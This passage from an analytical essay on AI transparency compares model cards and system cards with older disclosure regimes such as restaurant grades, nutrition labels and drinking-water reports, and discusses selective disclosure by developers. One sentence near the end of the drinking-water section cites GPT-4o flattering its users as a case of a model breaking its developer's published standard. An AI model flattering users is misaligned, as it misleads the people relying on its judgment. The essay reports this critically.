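| Companies' financial reports | Highly effective | Investors and analysts |
| Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles | Highly effective | Diners and restaurant managers |
| Banks' mortgage lending by race, sex and income | Highly effective | Campaigners and bank regulators |
| Nutrition labels | Moderately effective | Some shoppers |
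| Factories' releases of toxic chemicals | Moderately effective | Regulators, and companies worried about their reputation |
| Chemical hazards at work | Moderately effective | Companies that buy chemicals |
| Results of heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania | Ineffective overall | Some New York hospitals |
| Notice of factory closures | Ineffective | Hardly anyone |

Diners and shoppers are the main users of the disclosures in only two of the eight rows. The law required the disclosures in all eight rows, so companies that choose what to publish may well do worse.

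### Users

Los Angeles restaurants post their hygiene grades at the door, where diners decide whether to go in. AI users rarely see a disclosure at the point where they make a decision. The closest example may be the message in Claude Code about the lower reasoning effort, which users could act on without opening a system card.

The Los Angeles grades also allow a comparison between compulsory and voluntary disclosure, because some cities in the county required restaurants to post them and others left it optional. Fung and colleagues report these changes, from a 2003 study by the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie:

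| | Posting compulsory | Posting optional |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, A-grade restaurants | +5.7% | +3.3% |
| Revenue, B-grade restaurants | +0.7% | No significant difference from A |
| Revenue, C-grade restaurants | −1% | No significant difference from A |
| Average hygiene score | +5.3% | +3.9% |

Where restaurants could choose whether to post their inspection grades, diners did not clearly penalise those with poor grades. One possible reason is that diners thought a restaurant without a grade card hadn't been inspected yet. Someone who finds no risk results for an AI model could similarly assume that it hasn't been tested yet.

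The grades' effect on health is less certain. Fung and colleagues cite a 13% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness in the year after grading began. But in 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader found similar improvements in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California shortly before grading began, so admissions would have fallen anyway.

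Nutrition labels are a closer comparison, since they helped inspire the model card. According to Fung and colleagues, well-educated shoppers with an interest in health changed what they bought, while older and poorer shoppers did not. Dieters tended to look at fat rather than total calories. A label for AI models would probably also be most useful to people who already know what to look for. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend designing disclosures about training data for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can explain them to everyone else.

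### Businesses and programmers

Companies that build on a model have more expertise than most users and more to lose. Chemical hazard rules suggest how much this difference matters. American employers must keep a data sheet for each hazardous chemical, mainly for their workers' benefit, but workers understood only about 60% of the sheets' contents. The sheets proved more useful to the companies that bought the chemicals. In an early survey, 30% of employers had switched to safer chemicals.

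Companies that sell mainly to businesses score higher on the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI). This is consistent with business customers asking for documentation, but it doesn't show that they read it.

Hugging Face provides more direct evidence. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) counted 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. They then checked which sections of the cards developers had filled in.

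| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers explained how they had trained the model but left out how well it worked and where it failed. The share of model cards with a training section was rising, while the shares with limitations and evaluation sections were falling. About 85% of the environmental sections came from two model-building tools that automatically added standard text on carbon emissions. Developers may disclose more if their tools generate the text for them.

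Documentation seems to have improved since then. Mamirov and colleagues checked 100 Hugging Face cards for their December 2025 paper and found evaluation metrics in more than 90%. About 60% covered unsuitable uses, but only about 20% covered interpretability, or how a person can make sense of the model's outputs. The two studies chose and scored cards differently, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

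Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding a model card changes how often people download a model. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after each card was added, and did the same for 92 similar models without new cards. Anything that affected the whole site, such as growing interest in AI, should show up in both groups.

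The researchers uploaded the cards in two batches a week apart. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval: 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads in the comparison group did not change significantly. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, but the comparison group's rose by 2.4%, so the new cards made no visible difference.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell within the three weeks after each upload and should have reduced downloads in the comparison group too. The evidence that model cards increase downloads therefore comes from only 16 models, and the researchers call for larger trials.

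Even a reliable increase in downloads would be hard to interpret, because a card can make a model easier to find or start using without anyone reading about its flaws. An honest account of those flaws should sometimes reduce downloads, since some readers will learn that the model is wrong for them. The experiment tested whether documentation attracts users, not whether it helps them choose well. But if the 29% is roughly right, a developer who wants an audience has good reason to spend 40 minutes writing a card.

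### Researchers, journalists and campaigners

Researchers are probably the most dependable readers. They score the pledges, grade the training-data summaries and recalculate the compute figures, and their questions have led companies to publish more. There is much less evidence that their work has changed how companies build or test models.

Journalists have made good use of cases when companies change disclosures or fail to publish them on time, such as Anthropic dropping its pledge to pause and Google releasing the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card late. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter about the delay, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, which accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had published the card four months earlier, so the letter could affect only later models.

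Campaigners have achieved far more with data on American mortgages. Banks must report the race, sex and income of mortgage applicants. Borrowers hardly use this information, but campaigners have used it to build public cases against particular banks and negotiate better terms for their communities. When researchers at the Federal Reserve compared applicants with similar finances, they found banks rejected minority applicants 7 to 8 percentage points more often than white ones. Fung and colleagues credit the disclosures with helping to widen access to loans in the 1990s.

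The campaigners could compare banks because every bank reported the same items. Regulators also considered a bank's record of serving its community before approving a merger, which gave the bank a strong reason to negotiate. An AI campaigner who finds a gap in a system card can embarrass the company but usually has no comparable leverage over it.

### Legislators and officials

Legislators seem to have drawn more on the idea of voluntary disclosure than on what companies disclosed. California and New York now require safety frameworks of the kind some developers had already chosen to publish. Shen and colleagues also partly credit the training-data laws to academics who campaigned for "nutrition facts" for AI.

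Officials increasingly get information that the public doesn't. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* finds that both voluntary commitments and recent laws are shifting towards non-public disclosure. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, assessed 13 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Ai2. Five of the 13 (Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and what is now Meta) helped to found the nonprofit in 2016.

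*Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) describes a report on what developers publish about their models' effects after release. Two researchers reviewed more than 150 documents, divided four practices into 19 smaller activities, and rated progress over the past year separately for the leading organisations and the rest.

| Practice | Leaders | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on how people use the models | Significant | Limited or moderate |
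| Sharing research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and violations of company policy | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing feedback from users | Moderate | Moderate |

Partnership on AI gives the rest two different ratings for usage information, so the correct rating is uncertain. The ratings also measure progress, so a company that starts from almost nothing can rate well and still disclose little.

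The public now knows more than before about how people use AI models and which jobs the models might affect, but it still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Developers report AI-generated child sexual abuse material, for example, but the frequency of most other misuse is unknown. They have published warnings about entry-level jobs but have not published research on the risk of abuse among the workers who help make their models.

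These omissions also make it hard to tell whether disclosure works. Researchers would need a count of accidents to test whether better system cards reduce them. Wan and colleagues likewise list use and impact after release among the subjects companies are most opaque about.

Developers may have good reason to report to regulators in private, because a regulator can do more with a detailed report than the public can with a vague one. But if the regulator then does nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the report was reassuring or the regulator was negligent.

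### Can disclosure work if hardly anyone reads it?

The best-known critics of disclosure laws think they rarely work. Schneider and Ben-Shahar (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, blame the politics behind the laws, the incentives of the companies that have to comply, and above all ordinary people's limited ability to use the information. They add that the laws often harm the people they are supposed to help. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

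Food labelling provides some support for this view. Shen and colleagues report that American officials randomly sampled food in 1994 and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The responsible agencies later stopped random sampling. From 1998 to 2008 the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

A newer United States rule requiring companies to declare sesame, which can cause dangerous allergic reactions, backfired. More products listed sesame as an ingredient, since a company is less likely to be punished for declaring too much than too little. Some bakers added sesame so that they could declare it, which left people with the allergy fewer foods to choose from. AI developers face a similar temptation. A company that writes that its training data "may include" copyrighted works protects itself but doesn't tell authors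 whether it used their work.

*Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, responds that critics of disclosure overreach and ignore many situations in which it does seem to work. It can work partly because experts, as well as consumers, read the information and may act on it, and because a company may improve simply because it has to publish its own results.

Something like this seems to have happened in New York, which publishes death rates after heart surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Patients and insurers hardly used the figures, and better hospitals did not gain market share, but hospitals with very poor ratings improved. But under a similar scheme in Pennsylvania, more than half of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. An AI developer could similarly avoid the tests its model is most likely to fail.

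The effects of disclosure have been measured better for drinking water. A 1996 American law requires water suppliers to report contaminants to their customers every year, and larger suppliers have to mail the report to each household. The economists Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead compared Massachusetts suppliers that had to mail their reports with those that didn't, before and after the rule. They estimated that mailing reduced violations of the standards by 30–44% and severe health violations by 40–57%. The Transparency Policy Project, Fung and colleagues' research group, also reports the figure for severe violations.

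A likely explanation for the result is that managers did not want to send bad news to every home in town, or to deal with the complaints and political pressure afterwards. This could have affected their decisions even if many households threw the report away unread. Competition for customers doesn't explain the result, because households can't normally switch to another water supplier.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Data from more states support the claim that the basic duty to report has an effect, but the evidence for mailing is less clear. Some violations also go unrecorded. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that 14 sampled states had failed to report, or had misreported, 26% of health violations.

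AI developers have less to fear from their own reports than water suppliers do, because they choose most of their tests and set their own risk thresholds. A water supplier has to compare its results with government limits, and exceeding one is plainly bad news. Disclosure should have the most effect where a company has published a clear standard and outsiders can see the company break it, as they could when OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users.

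### False assurance

A disclosure can leave readers worse off if they mistake part of the truth for all of it. Before it collapsed in 2001, Enron hid huge losses from investors who relied on the oldest and most trusted disclosure system in the United States. In *EPA's New Rules for Drinking Water Right-to-Know Reporting Are a 'Mixed Bag'*, the environmental campaign group NRDC complains that water reports often contain incorrect or disingenuous statements, which the 2024 rules still don't explicitly forbid. A household that is wrongly told its water is safe has less reason to buy a filter than if it had received no report.

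Shen and colleagues cite a similar accusation against technology companies, "transparency-washing", in which a company uses disclosure to give the illusion of real change. A system card can mislead in this way even if every sentence in it is true. If a developer publishes only the safety tests its model passed, a reader may conclude that the model is safe, when without the card they would have remained unsure.

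Selective disclosure is common in AI. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, such as those for fairness and privacy, though most publish results from tests of what their models can do. But this shows only that readers get incomplete information, and many of them may realise that.

There is less evidence that anyone has been misled. The clearest case is the misreading of DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost, which concerned money rather than safety. The Hugging Face experiment is also suggestive. Downloads rose in the second batch although the models had not changed, so the cards may have given people more confidence in the models. The cards may equally have saved people the trouble of working out how to run them.

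Researchers could test whether a model card that shows only favourable results misleads readers. They could give one group that card, a second group the full results and a third group no card, then ask all three to predict how the model will perform on a new task. If the first group overestimated the model by more than the group with no card, the partial card would have misled them. Developers could reduce this risk now by listing the tests they did not run, or did not publish, beside the results they report.
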